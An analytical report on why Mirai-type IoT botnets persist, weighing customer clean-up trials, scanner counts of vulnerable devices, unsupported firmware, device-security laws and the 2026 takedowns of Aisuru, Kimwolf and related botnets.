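The owners' actions could explain part of the result. Among 60 interviewed customers who remembered reading the notice, 22 said they had disconnected a device, 22 had changed a password and 23 had reset a device. Only one mentioned updating firmware. Many misunderstood the problem. According to the provider's records, about a third of the quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which does not clean an infected camera. These customers took longer to remove the infection, but about 90% of them did so within two weeks.

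Disconnecting a camera removes it from the pool of vulnerable devices. Resetting the router may do the same, because on some models a reset closes the ports that let outsiders reach the camera. Either change could last for months.

However, most of the customers who were never told about their infections also stayed clean for at least three weeks, though nobody had asked them to do any of this. Çetin and colleagues conclude that whatever protected these customers may also explain most of the low reinfection rate among those who were told. This remains uncertain because the five-month result covers only quarantined customers, and those who were never told might have been reinfected more often over five months.

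Many devices may be exposed only briefly. Çetin and colleagues give the example of a storage device that becomes infected at a friend's house before its owner takes it home again. If the home router blocks connections from outside, the device will stay clean even though its password has not changed. This would fit the many short infections and the lack of reinfections.

Researchers could test this explanation by scanning each customer's address during the infection and again a month later. If the device no longer answered, it had probably left the pool of vulnerable devices. If it still answered and accepted the old password, something else must have prevented reinfection.

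### Later studies of customers

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar trial with 177 customers of a Dutch provider and its subsidiary in May and June 2019. A mail server fault meant that 43 customers never got their email, so the researchers moved them to the group that was not notified. That left 102 customers in that group, 59 in the walled garden and only 16 who were emailed. The researchers called customers two weeks after notifying them, or two weeks after detection for the group that was not notified, and 95 answered their questions.

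Of those 95 customers, 43 of the 50 who were notified were clean (86%), compared with 23 of the 45 who were not notified (51%). Notification again seems to help, but customers chose whether to take part in the survey. About two thirds of the notified customers took part, compared with only 44% of the others.

The 51% is well below the 74% in the first trial, possibly because Rodríguez and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted any scanning from a customer's connection as an infection, even if it lacked Mirai's pattern, and kept monitoring until the end of August. Some customers who counted as clean in the first trial might have failed this test. Rodríguez and colleagues also found both Mirai and other scanning in some homes, and estimated that competing malware lowered the probability of a successful clean-up by 54%. This makes competing malware a more plausible part of the explanation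 than Çetin and colleagues thought, though the two trials also involved different devices.

Only 24% of the notified customers took all five recommended steps, but 92% took at least one. According to the researchers' model, taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32%. Receiving the notice had a larger effect than following its steps, which suggests that many customers found their own solution.

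For *The Thing Doesn't Have a Name* (2021), Bouwmeester, Rodríguez and colleagues listened by phone in mid-2020 as 17 customers with infected devices tried to follow the same five steps. Only four completed them. Three managed to change the password of the device they suspected. Four others didn't know how, and four believed it had no password. One man could not look up the maker of his camera because the only name printed on it was "IP-camera", and he threw it away.

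Fourteen of the 17 customers were clean for the four days after the call, but in the next two weeks the infection returned for three of them. This is a much higher rate than the five out of 97 in five months that Çetin and colleagues found, but they treated any infection within 35 days as a failed cleanup, so they would not have counted these three customers as reinfected. The results are compatible if some homes remain exposed and are reinfected within days or weeks, while most others stay clean for a long time.

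In the study by Bouwmeester and colleagues, nine customers switched their router off and on instead of resetting it to its factory settings, and the infection returned for four of them. It returned for one of the six who did a factory reset. This difference would be expected if a factory reset hides the infected device from outsiders, but the numbers are far too small to establish that.

Three customers pointed out that they would have to set up port forwarding again after a reset. Port forwarding tells the router to pass outside connections to a particular device, so restoring it could expose the device again. One of the three refused to reset for this reason.

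### How the total can stay level

The number of bots can stay the same even if most devices are never reinfected, as long as other devices take their place. At the provider in the first trial, the telescope initially detected about 150 infected addresses a day. If each infection lasted a week on average, about 21 newly infected homes a day would keep that number steady. Over five months, that comes to about 3,200 homes, a tiny share of several million customers, without any home being infected twice.

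The number at this provider fell below 80 a day by the end of the trial. The quarantines may have contributed, but the trial had no comparison group for the provider as a whole.

*Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware?* (Noroozian, Turcios Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) tracked Mirai and its variants from January 2016 to May 2020, focusing on 342 broadband providers in 83 countries. The number of infections worldwide peaked in late 2016, then declined and was fairly stable from 2018 onwards. If infections in other countries ended as quickly as in the customer trials, new ones must have continuously replaced them.

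The replacements may be devices that were already in use. In the 2019 trial, 33 of the 95 survey respondents thought that their infected device was a Raspberry Pi, a small computer popular with hobbyists. That April, a Mirai variant had begun to exploit a flaw in Domoticz, a home automation program that often runs on these computers. Many of them had probably been in use for some time before the exploit added them to the vulnerable pool. An old camera can also enter the pool if its owner changes a router setting.

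This affects how quickly the pool could shrink. In the epidemic model, the pool took about 3.5 years to halve after the inflow stopped, because devices left only at the end of their service life. If most devices leave within weeks because they are no longer exposed, new ones must enter just as fast to keep the pool the same size. Measures that slow the inflow, such as routers that don't automatically open paths to devices, could then shrink the pool within months. The small group of permanently exposed devices would decline more slowly and could account for most infections at any given time.

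### Closing ports had no clear effect

Noroozian and colleagues found no significant effect on Mirai infections when providers closed the network ports that Mirai uses, although closing them should help if a lack of exposure keeps devices clean. They counted how many addresses at each provider answered on the ports for Telnet, file transfer and remote router management. At more than 75% of the providers, fewer addresses answered on the Telnet and file-transfer ports over time. The statistical model compared infections across providers in 2018–2020 and accounted for the number of subscribers, the country's level of technological development, and earlier infections and open ports.

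General network hygiene did make a difference in the model, where it was measured by reductions in other malware and in badly configured servers that attackers can use to amplify floods of traffic. Providers in the top quarter for reducing other IoT malware had at least 48% fewer Mirai infections than those in the bottom quarter. For reducing malware on ordinary computers, the difference was at least 29%.

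The result for ports is consistent with the idea that devices stay clean when outsiders can't reach them. Noroozian and colleagues suggest that Mirai's newer variants switched to other ports. Çetin and colleagues had found that the ports for devices' web pages overtook Telnet as the main target. If bots can still reach a camera through its web page, closing Telnet doesn't protect it, but unplugging it does.

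The evidence for general hygiene is weaker than it may seem. The model already accounts for how many other infections each provider had in 2016–2018, so a larger reduction mostly means that the provider had fewer other infections in 2018–2020. The result therefore shows little more than that providers with little other malware in those years also had little Mirai. Good handling of infected customers could cause this, but so could putting many customers behind one shared address, which would reduce every count of infected addresses.

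Closing ports may work when the problem is limited to particular devices, as a case at one Japanese provider suggests. In late 2017, researchers traced a rise in Mirai infections in the provider's network to unpatched devices that came from a single manufacturer and had no automatic updates. By February 2018, infections had fallen sharply, and so had the number of addresses that answered on Telnet. Noroozian and colleagues suspect that the provider restricted access to Telnet, but they could not confirm it.

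### Would the same happen elsewhere?

The three customer studies include fewer than 600 people, and researchers at Delft University of Technology led all of them. Çetin and colleagues also found unprompted clean-up at four other providers, but all were in the same country as the first. Noroozian and colleagues recorded the highest Mirai peaks in Brazil, Egypt, Great Britain, Iran and Vietnam, and none of these studies includes a comparable trial from any of those countries.

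Reinfection could be much more common in places where the infected device is usually the router. In the first trial, only about a fifth of the identified devices were routers. A household can leave a camera unplugged, but unplugging the router cuts the whole home off from the internet. The router also connects directly to the internet, so no other device in the home shields it from bots. If a provider has given millions of customers a router with an exposed flaw, those customers are unlikely to stop being vulnerable by accident.

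The high rate of unprompted clean-up also depended on restarts removing the malware. Çetin and colleagues expected the rate to fall once malware became persistent, meaning that it could survive a restart. If the persistent botnet programs of 2026 work on household devices, unplugging an infected camera overnight would not clean it.

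## Counts of vulnerable devices, and what adds to or removes them

The customer trials were too small to show how many devices are vulnerable worldwide. Most estimates come from companies such as Censys and Shodan, which contact addresses across the internet and record which ones respond. Their scans find exposed devices, but an exposed device is vulnerable only if a bot can break into it.

### How a scan finds devices

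A port is a numbered entrance through which a device offers a service, such as a login or a web page. Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe in *Censys* how their company's scanner first sends short connection requests to many ports at each address. An answer doesn't reliably mean that a working service is there, so the scanner connects again, identifies the service's protocol, and completes a normal exchange. The reply often contains a banner, a line of text that names the program and its version. Censys uses such details to infer the device's maker and sometimes the model.

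Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten most common ports, but only 62% of services across all 65,000 or so ports. It scans the popular ports daily but takes nine months to scan every port. It could therefore miss many cameras and recorders, because fewer than 3% of web services use the standard web port. Counts also depend on the scanner's location. Wan, Izhikevich and colleagues scanned from seven networks and found that a scan from a single network missed between 1.6% and 8.4% of web hosts on average. Changing addresses can cause double-counting, since a router may appear under both its old and new addresses until Censys deletes the old record.

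These errors are small compared with the disagreements over particular models. *A Measurement Study on the (In)security of End-of-Life (EoL) Embedded Devices* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) looked up ten D-Link models that the maker no longer supports. For one camera, the search engines BinaryEdge, Shodan and ZoomEye listed 84, 213 and 8,486 devices respectively. The researchers then contacted the listed devices, or a random 500 of them, to check that they were online and the right model. Only 118 of ZoomEye's 500 passed, which suggests that its list contained about 2,000 real cameras. ZoomEye's raw figure was therefore about four times too high, and the other two engines had missed most of the cameras.

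### Why a version number doesn't prove a flaw

The easiest way to label a device as vulnerable is to read the version in its banner and look it up in a list of known flaws. Huang, Griffioen and colleagues tested this method on 20 flaws in *Trust but Verify* (2025). They sent harmless test requests to systems that Shodan had labelled vulnerable from the banner alone, and found that over 95% of the labels were false positives.

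Backporting, in which a developer adds a fix to an old version of a program, is one reason scans can overcount vulnerable devices. The banner may still show the old version number, so the scanner reports a flaw that is no longer there.

The 95% may not apply to cameras and routers. Huang and colleagues needed flaws they could reproduce in ready-made test environments, which favours server software, and they don't claim that their 20 flaws represent the thousands that Shodan tracks in this way. Scanners also miss vulnerable systems. For a few dozen flaws, Shodan sends its own test requests, and most of the systems it reported on that basis were vulnerable. But Huang and colleagues found many more vulnerable systems that it had missed.

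### Boa and the chip maker's kit

Boa, a web server that its developers abandoned in 2005, often serves a device's login and settings page. In July 2026, Censys still found more than 500,000 hosts running Boa, about 82,000 of which exposed a Wi-Fi camera.

Realtek, whose wireless chips are in many routers and repeaters, includes Boa in the development kit it supplies with them. ONEKEY, a security company then called IoT Inspector, examined this kit after finding a Realtek chip inside a cable modem. The chip ran a small Linux system, separate from the modem's main one, with programs from Realtek's kit. The company found more than a dozen flaws in those programs and identified at least 65 affected vendors, whose products included routers, cameras, lighting gateways and toys.

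Realtek's settings page came in two versions, one built on the Boa web server and one on a different server, and both had the same flaws. Those flaws were therefore in code Realtek had added, and replacing Boa with the other server would not have removed them. Boa has known flaws of its own, and Microsoft's *Vulnerable SDK components lead to supply chain risks* (2022) warns that one could let an attacker run code remotely.

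Realtek didn't notice the flaws in its code for more than a decade. Device makers had the source code, which they needed to build the software for their own hardware, but most didn't check it. Security testers had reported some of the flaws to individual makers, who fixed their own copies but never told Realtek, so other brands kept shipping the faulty code.

Even when the chip maker knows about a flaw, a fix may not reach the device. According to ONEKEY, Realtek released a corrected version of its newest kit and promised patches for an older one, though these would need adapting. The oldest kit got no fix because Realtek no longer supported it. Microsoft adds that some device makers may have left the available patches out of their firmware, and that the patches don't cover Boa's own flaws. An owner could therefore install every available update and still have a vulnerable router.

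Long delays are common with other components too. *AutoFirm* (2024) compared the software libraries in IoT firmware with their latest releases. About 80% of the reused libraries were at least 50 versions behind, and 80% took more than two years to move to a newer version. This shows how rarely makers update the parts they didn't write, though being 50 versions behind doesn't mean having 50 flaws, since some projects release a new version every week.

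No one knows how many Boa hosts a bot could infect. Nobody maintains Boa, so a host reporting an old version is less likely to have a backported fix than one reporting an old version of maintained server software. But ONEKEY found that some brands used Realtek's web server as supplied, while others removed features or added their own login check. A flaw that gives full control of one brand's router may therefore be useless against another's.

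Microsoft became interested in Boa while investigating attacks on India's electricity grid. It concluded that every IP address on a published list linked to the attacks had been running Boa, and some of these addresses were later involved in downloading a Mirai variant. The attackers may have got in another way, because Microsoft also saw attempts to guess default passwords on the same devices, and a device with a twenty-year-old web server probably has other weaknesses.

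Estimates for the Realtek flaws are even less certain. Bitdefender quotes the researchers' total of close to a million affected devices, which they got by multiplying 198 distinct device signatures by an assumed 5,000 sales each. An average of 50,000 sales would make the total nearly ten million.

### Devices that makers no longer support

Wang and colleagues used lists of discontinued models from D-Link, TP-Link and Netgear to count devices past the end of support. They searched ZoomEye weekly from June 2020 to May 2021, beginning with D-Link models and adding TP-Link, Netgear and more D-Link models in November 2020. In the last search they counted 2,166,088 active devices, including about 1.1 million routers and nearly a million cameras.

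The true number could be much lower. In the researchers' earlier test of ten models, only about 44% of ZoomEye's listings would have passed the full check. For the main count, they dropped addresses that no longer answered, but they don't describe checking the model again. An address reassigned from an old camera to somebody else's new router could still count. If dropping unresponsive addresses had removed none of the errors, the total would be closer to one million.

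Only 128,759 of these devices, or about 6%, were reachable through Telnet, which Mirai originally used to infect devices. Others could be vulnerable through their web pages, and about 1.17 million belonged to D-Link models with at least one known flaw. That figure counts every device of an affected model as flawed, although the devices were not tested individually.

| What the researchers counted | Number | Date |
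|---|---|---|
| Exposed Boa components, Microsoft | Over 1 million | One week in 2022 |
| Hosts running Boa, Censys | Over 500,000 | July 2026 |
| Login pages of one type of fibre-optic home router, Censys | 117,000 | 2026 |
| Active devices past end of support, three makers, Wang and colleagues | 2.17 million | May 2021 |

The rows overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. The router figure counts exposed devices and could easily be misread as a count of vulnerable ones. Censys suggests that many owners left these routers on factory settings or failed to restrict access to the login page. A visible login page is evidence of unrestricted access, but it doesn't show whether the owner changed the password.

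### How quickly old devices disappear

The earlier examples of the pool equation assumed that devices last five years on average. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which users expected IoT devices to last about a decade. People may replace devices such as routers sooner than they expect to, but if they do last ten years on average, a pool with no inflow would take about seven years to halve, instead of 3.5, and about 16 years to fall to a fifth of its size.

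Some devices stay in use for years after their makers stop supporting them. Wang and colleagues counted 293,478 devices whose makers had ended support more than five years earlier. One D-Link model, out of support since May 2013, still had 125,907 active devices. Average service life can't be calculated from these counts without knowing how many devices the makers had sold and when.

The count of unsupported devices stayed roughly stable over the ten months, apart from the jump when the researchers added more models. They expected a steady decline and suggest that continued sales may explain why there wasn't one, but the period was too short to be sure. Even if no more devices had come online in the six months after the last large addition, the count would have fallen by only about 10% with an average device lifetime of five years, or about 5% with a lifetime of ten. Outdated search results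 could easily hide a change that small.

Microsoft counted a million Boa components over a week in late 2022, and Censys counted 500,000 in July 2026. If the two counts measured the same thing, the number halved in three years and eight months. That would fit an average service life of about five years with no new Boa devices, or a shorter life with some new ones. However, a device that changed address during Microsoft's week could appear more than once. Censys also reports a gradual move away from Boa in its own data over the last few years, which is better evidence of a decline. It doesn't show whether people scrapped the devices, makers replaced Boa in an update, or internet providers blocked access.

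Owners probably install few updates themselves, as the interviews in the first customer trial suggested. An internet provider can remove or fix many routers with one decision, as Deutsche Telekom did in 2016, but the scans can't measure how often this happens because they record only that a device has stopped responding.

Updates can also become harder to install as a device ages. If its owner needs a phone app to change a password or install firmware, the app's withdrawal can make a patchable device unpatchable. The fix for Zmodo's cameras, for example, came through a phone app. Kang and colleagues collected 61,500 IoT-related Android apps that had either left the Google Play store by March 2025 or gone two years without an update. In a sample from the wider set of apps that their software had classified as IoT-related, a third were misclassified, so the real number may be nearer 41,000.

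### How the pool grows

Shops can keep selling a device after its maker has stopped patching it. Wang and colleagues found 40 unsupported D-Link models for sale on Amazon, but they don't say how many were leftover stock and how many were second-hand, or how many units people bought. A second-hand sale adds to the number of vulnerable devices online only if the device would otherwise have stayed unused.

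Newly discovered flaws in devices already in use also add to the number of vulnerable devices. Wang and colleagues collected 294 flaws in unsupported D-Link models and found that 182 of them, or 62%, were discovered after support ended. D-Link stopped supporting one router in December 2010, and researchers found 16 flaws in it between 2013 and 2019. In total, 673,511 active devices belonged to models with at least one flaw discovered too late for normal support.

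Makers sometimes release a fix after official support ends, but coverage is poor. Wang and colleagues found 97 combinations of a flaw and an affected model for six flaws that D-Link had patched this way. Only 28 had a working fix, and another 17 had a fix that attackers could bypass. In one model, a flaw that D-Link fixed in 2013 returned in the 2015 firmware.

A late fix can even help attackers. Wang and colleagues compared firmware from before and after a patch to work out what the flaw looked like, then searched for it in other models. They found 13 vulnerable models that the public databases had missed. An attacker could do the same, and would probably find those models unpatched. D-Link had successfully fixed 69% of the cases that appeared in the US government's vulnerability database, but only 21% of those that did not.

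### What blocked attacks show

Security companies also count attacks. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* reports that Zscaler, which filters internet traffic for organisations, blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving IoT devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Mirai made up 92.9% of the distinct pieces of malware that Zscaler saw.

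The 92.9% figure measures the variety of payloads. Anyone can modify Mirai's leaked code and compile it for several processors, so a hundred small operators may produce a thousand unique payloads while infecting few devices. Zscaler's 2025 report gave Mirai roughly 40%, but that was its share of blocked transactions, so the two figures can't be compared.

Zscaler's customers aren't representative of the world's homes. Germany became the most targeted country in Zscaler's data largely because of one campaign against a single chemical manufacturer.

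The oldest flaw targeted in the blocked traffic was a 13-year-old one in Linksys routers. Zscaler's researchers thought the attempts probably came from scanning for equipment that might still be vulnerable. Trying an old exploit uses almost no resources, so an operator has little reason to remove it even if hardly any targets are left. Mozi, which was still spreading in 2025 without any new exploits, is better evidence that old flaws matter.

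### Laws that act on new devices

The most relevant recent laws mainly change what companies may sell. The UK's rules under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 took effect on April 29, 2024. They require each device to have its own password or let the user set one, which should rule out camera models that ship with the same Telnet password on every unit. Makers must also publish how long they will provide security updates, but the rules set no minimum period.

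The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring secure default settings and security updates throughout a support period. Its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. Makers must base the support period on how long people can expect to use the product, and it must normally last at least five years. If every camera lasted ten years and makers supported each for only the five-year minimum, half of the cameras in use would be out of support at any time.

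From September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, including flaws in products sold before the Act's main duties begin. It doesn't require them to fix the flaws in those older products.

Censys describes two US measures, a 2020 law that covers devices the federal government buys and a voluntary security label. Two measures from 2026 are stricter but narrow. In February, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to find and remove unsupported edge devices, such as routers and firewalls at the border of a network. In March, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) stopped approving new models of foreign-made consumer routers, with some exceptions. The FCC's measure depends on where a router comes from, regardless of whether it has a fixed password or a long support period, and owners can keep using the routers they have.

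| Measure | Start | Does it reach devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| UK ban on universal default passwords | April 2024 | No |
| CISA order on unsupported edge devices | February 2026 | Yes, but only in federal civilian agencies |
| FCC restriction on foreign-made routers | March 2026 | No |
| EU duty to report exploited flaws | September 2026 | Yes, but it doesn't require a fix |
| EU main security and support duties | December 2027 | Only if someone substantially modifies them |

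None of the device counts shows an effect of these laws, because none separates devices sold before a law took effect from those sold afterwards. Even a large effect would take time to appear. If the UK ban had stopped every sale of a vulnerable device from its first day, the country's pool of vulnerable devices would have shrunk by about 39% by early October 2026, assuming an average service life of five years, or by about 22%, assuming ten. Newly discovered flaws would add devices to the pool and make the fall smaller.

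Researchers could look for an effect sooner by testing devices and comparing the results by the year each model went on sale. If the password rule works, models first sold in Britain after April 2024 should rarely accept a shared factory login, even while older cameras still do.

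## What happened after takedowns and clean-up operations

Rules for new devices do not stop botnets that are already running. Police, prosecutors, internet providers and at least one vigilante have tried to stop these botnets. They chose different targets, and that choice largely determined what was left for the next botnet operator.

| Target | Cases | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Command servers | RapperBot (2025), Aisuru and Kimwolf (2026) | The infection and the flaw |
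| The infection | VPNFilter (2018), KV and Moobot (2024) | The flaw |
| The flaw | Deutsche Telekom (2016) | A working device without that flaw |
| The device | BrickerBot (2017) | Nothing, if the damage is permanent |

### Kimwolf's devices behind home routers

Aisuru is a descendant of Mirai that appeared in late 2024 and infects routers and video recorders through known flaws. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), its operators used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices. Kimwolf mostly infects cheap TV boxes. Mirai could not have reached most of them because they usually sit behind a home router that blocks connections from outside.

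Kimwolf got in through residential proxy networks, which relay paying customers' traffic through home connections so that it seems to come from those homes. The relaying software gets onto devices in two ways, according to Nokia's *One year later* (2026), an article by Craig Labovitz of Deepfield, the company's network security business. Some app developers are paid to include it in games and utilities, often without telling users, and some TV boxes and digital photo frames leave the factory with a backdoor installed.

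Many proxy services failed to stop customers from sending traffic into the home network or back to the proxy device itself. Many of these devices also had the Android Debug Bridge, a maintenance service for developers, switched on without a password. An attacker could therefore rent access to a proxy network and infect the devices in it without searching the internet for them. The security startup Synthient found that at least 67% of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet had this unprotected service on by default (The Hacker News, *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices via Exposed ADB*, 2026).

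Estimates of Kimwolf's size vary. The Justice Department put it at over a million devices in its text on the later arrest, reprinted by Alaska Native News (2026). The Chinese research group XLab estimated 1.8 million, and Synthient more than two million. *The $30 Trojan horse* (Meyer, 2026), a talk by another Deepfield researcher, gives about three million active bots.

Meyer also estimates that attackers could exploit 100 to 200 million devices through proxy software, which he calls 100 to 200 times the size of older botnets. He gets that ratio by comparing the devices that attackers might infect with the roughly one million bots that older botnets actually had at their peak. By his figures, Kimwolf held at most 3% of these devices, and nobody has shown that the rest all have an open maintenance service.

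Kimwolf's operators found a way into a different and much larger set of devices than Mirai's old cameras and recorders, and many of these devices were new. Kimwolf's growth is therefore weak evidence about whether the old cameras and recorders are running out.

### The seizures of March 19, 2026

The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes an operation against the Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad botnets. US investigators used court warrants to seize virtual servers, US-registered domains and other infrastructure. Canadian and German police acted at the same time against people they suspected of running the botnets.

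The department said that the operators had infected more than three million devices, hundreds of thousands of them in the United States. Some attacks had reached about 30 terabits per second (Tbps), nearly 50 times the size of the 2016 attack on Krebs's site. Aisuru had issued more than 200,000 attack commands, JackSkid 90,000, Kimwolf 25,000 and Mossad 1,000.

The operation aimed to cut communication with the bots, prevent further infections and limit future attacks. The release does not mention any attempt to remove malware from the devices or fix their flaws. An infected TV box was in the same condition on March 20 as on March 18, except that the botnet's operator might no longer be able to reach it.

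The seizures also left out a fifth botnet, Cecilio, which Nokia's *Breaking a botnet DDoS "Enigma" code* (2026) links to the other four through shared resources. Nokia's researchers found the same unusual change to an encryption method in several of the programs and concluded that one operation was behind them. Each of the five botnets received commands by a different method, so losing one command channel did not cut off the others.

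Labovitz reports that Kimwolf had stopped operating by June 2026 and that the record-breaking attacks had slowed. More than 20 smaller botnets have taken its place and compete for the same devices. The median attack now uses 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands, but the successors launch at least as many attacks, up to 10,000 a day.

This is roughly what the epidemic model predicts when rival botnets are ready to infect the freed devices. An earlier example came in 2025, when police took down RapperBot, a botnet of video recorders. Meyer says that Aisuru then absorbed its devices. He puts RapperBot at 30,000 to 50,000 bots and Aisuru at 300,000 to 500,000, so even if Aisuru took every RapperBot device, at least five-sixths of its bots came from elsewhere.

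### Counting Aisuru's command addresses

Censys tracked Aisuru through ThreatFox, a public database where security researchers and volunteers report the addresses of command servers. Only 9% of the reported Aisuru addresses were still active after the seizures, but within four months the total number of reported addresses was more than double what it had been before the takedown.

The 9% figure is more reliable than the doubling because it tracks a fixed list of addresses. The doubling depends on how many people were looking for Aisuru servers, and a Justice Department announcement naming the botnet could easily have prompted more people to look. Censys warns that such databases contain false reports and that more reports do not necessarily mean more servers.

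Operators may also change servers more often once police start seizing them. An operator who moves to a new server every week uses about 17 addresses in four months, but never more than one at a time. Censys doesn't say whether its later total excludes addresses that had already gone offline. A server count also doesn't measure the number of bots, since one server can command ten devices or a million. The data support only the conclusion that somebody was running new Aisuru command servers within months.

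Censys also counted Android Debug Bridge services reachable from the open internet. The count fell by more than 500 in the week after the takedown, then returned to about its level of a year earlier. The drop may have been a coincidence, because seizing a command server does not turn off this maintenance service on TV boxes. The counts are also a poor measure of Kimwolf's pool of devices, because most of those devices are behind routers, where an internet scan cannot reach them.

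### From one million endpoints to eight or nine million

Labovitz writes that the number of endpoints taking part in DDoS attacks each day rose from about one million to 8–9 million "over the last year". That rise is measured from the first half of 2025, before Kimwolf existed, and part of it came from Kimwolf's growth before March 2026. The takedown therefore can't account for the whole rise, although Censys gives that impression by repeating the figures straight after describing Kimwolf's break-up.

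Some evidence suggests that the number of endpoints kept rising after the seizures. Meyer's talk, which mentions a botnet found on March 28, gives five million. *The $30 attack box* (Meyer, 2026), a later version of the talk, gives eight million. If the chart in each talk ended shortly before he presented it, the number grew by 60% within a couple of months of the takedown. But the first chart may have used older data, in which case some of the growth came earlier.

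Neither Labovitz nor Meyer defines "endpoint", which could mean a device, an internet address or a household. The choice matters for Kimwolf because Synthient saw about 12 million addresses a week from a botnet of some two million devices. Addresses would outnumber devices by less over a single day, and devices sharing an address would also lower the address count.

The change in device type could have inflated the reported growth. Meyer notes that the older botnets consisted of cameras, recorders and routers with mostly fixed addresses, while the newer ones consist of consumer devices behind routers and shared addresses. If Nokia counts addresses, and the newer devices change theirs more often, the count would rise even if the number of infected devices stayed the same. This could explain part of an eightfold rise but probably not most of it, because few home connections change address several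 times a day.

The number of endpoints is also hard to reconcile with the size of the successor botnets. Twenty-five botnets of 30,000 devices would have 750,000 in total, less than a tenth of Nokia's eight or nine million. Operators may use only some of their bots in each attack, and a few botnets may be far larger than the median, but Nokia's figures still leave most of the endpoints unaccounted for.

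The network company Lumen sees nearly 20 million distinct addresses a day across the more than 30 malicious proxy networks it tracks. That makes a total of several million infected devices plausible, but the figure counts proxies, which do not necessarily take part in attacks.

Nokia helped with the takedown and sees traffic inside many providers' networks, so it had good access to the evidence. But it also sells protection against these attacks, and Labovitz's article recommends its product. The rise is probably real, but the figures don't show how much larger or smaller it would have been without the seizures.

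### Attacks got larger, then smaller

In the first half of the year, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for about a fifth of the web, counted 935 attacks on its network that exceeded one terabit per second, with 130 in the first quarter and 805 in the second (Cloudflare, 2026). The third-quarter figure comes from its next report (Cloudflare, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 Tbps |
|---|---|
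| January–March | 130 |
| April–June | 805 |
| July–September | 251 |

The second report suggests that the 69% fall in the third quarter may reflect the action against the four botnets. But the seizures came twelve days before the end of the first quarter, and the number of very large attacks rose sixfold in the second. The action could have taken more than three months to have an effect if the remaining operators gradually ran out of large botnets. Even so, the third quarter had almost twice as many of these attacks as the first.

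Some of the rise and fall may be unrelated to IoT devices. In an amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. Attacks that used one type of office directory server in this way grew by 580% in the second quarter and almost disappeared in the third. Cloudflare doesn't break down the attacks above one terabit by method, so the share that came from infected devices is unclear.

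The count could also fall if botnets became smaller, even if the number of infected devices stayed the same. Meyer describes Drifter, a botnet that appeared after the takedown and produced 2.6 Tbps from 80,000 sources, about 33 Mbps each. At that rate, 20,000 to 30,000 devices would produce 0.65 to 1 Tbps, just under Cloudflare's threshold. Such an attack would still be larger than the 2016 attack on Krebs's site.

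Changes in where the traffic comes from are easier to confirm, because two companies observed them. Labovitz writes that the US share of residential proxy traffic dropped sharply and that traffic from Brazil replaced a significant part of what was lost. Cloudflare found that Brazil overtook the United States as the largest source of attack requests in the first half of 2026 and supplied 21.4% of them in the second quarter.

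The cause is less clear. The text of Labovitz's article connects the US decline with the March operation, but the caption to his chart attributes it to the disruption of IPIDEA, a large Chinese proxy service. Google carried out that disruption in January, according to the threat-monitoring company GreyNoise. Several other interventions took place in the same six months.

| Date | Intervention |
|---|---|
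| December 2025 | Takedowns of Kimwolf command servers |
| December 27, 2025 | IPIDEA blocks access to home networks through its proxies |
| January 2, 2026 | Synthient publishes the weakness Kimwolf used |
| January 2026 | Google disrupts IPIDEA |
| March 19, 2026 | Seizures against four botnets |
| April 2026 | Operation PowerOFF against DDoS-for-hire services in 21 countries |
| May 20, 2026 | Canadian police arrest Kimwolf's alleged operator |

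In its first report, Cloudflare tentatively linked the decline in attack traffic after April to Operation PowerOFF, which took down 53 domains. In its second, it tentatively linked the later fall in large attacks to the March seizures. Either explanation could be right, but quarterly totals can't distinguish between them.

### Kimwolf's code after the arrest

The man arrested in May was a 23-year-old from Ottawa. KrebsOnSecurity reported that he faced charges in Canada and the United States, where the maximum sentence would be ten years. He had been extradited to the United States by August, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*.

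The same article describes a version of Kimwolf active since February, a month before the seizures. Its bots look up their command server in the Ethereum Name Service, a directory stored on thousands of computers. No registrar controls the record, so police cannot have it reassigned as they would an ordinary domain name. If the lookup fails, the bots turn to an address on Tor, a network that hides where a server is. Unit 42, which analysed this version, says the developers added the Tor backup in response to the server takedowns of December 2025.

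This seems to contradict Nokia's statement that Kimwolf is no longer active, but Nokia was describing the command system it helped take down, whereas Unit 42 analysed a program. Unit 42 also uses the names Kimwolf and Aisuru for the same botnet. CyberScoop adds that new people may now be operating the program under a well-known name. The original operation may well have ended while others took over its code and many of its devices.

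Takedowns gave the remaining operators a reason to build command systems that are harder to seize. Police can still seize the servers if they find them in a country that cooperates. Unit 42's analysis placed the servers behind the new version in Russia.

Mirai-type botnets remained active through the rest of 2026. Cloudflare attributes 46.5% of the attack traffic it blocked in the third quarter to Mirai. It also gives a figure of 57.23 petabytes for this traffic, but that is only 21% of the quarter's total and probably covers August alone.

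In November 2026, the Russian security company StormWall recorded attacks of up to 2.1 Tbps by a new botnet called Kairos, according to CNews' *Эксперты StormWall обнаружили в России первые DDoS-атаки с участием ботнета Kairos* (2026). Kairos infects Linux devices that accept Telnet logins without a password, an even simpler method than Mirai's. StormWall sells protection against such attacks and does not say how many devices are infected. But the case shows that in late 2026 an operator could still build a powerful botnet from devices that require no password.

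### Removing the infection

Cisco's Talos research group estimated that VPNFilter had infected at least half a million routers and storage units by May 2018. Restarting a device removed everything except the malware's first stage, which then had to download the rest again. The FBI advised people to reboot their devices and, at the same time, seized a domain that the first stage used for these downloads. A restarted device could no longer fetch the harmful parts from that domain, and its request revealed its address to investigators.

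Restarting devices after the seizure gave incomplete protection, because VPNFilter's first stage could also wait for its operators to contact it directly. The devices also still had the flaws and factory passwords that had let VPNFilter in. Without the seizure, a restart would have achieved much less, because the device would have downloaded the missing parts again.

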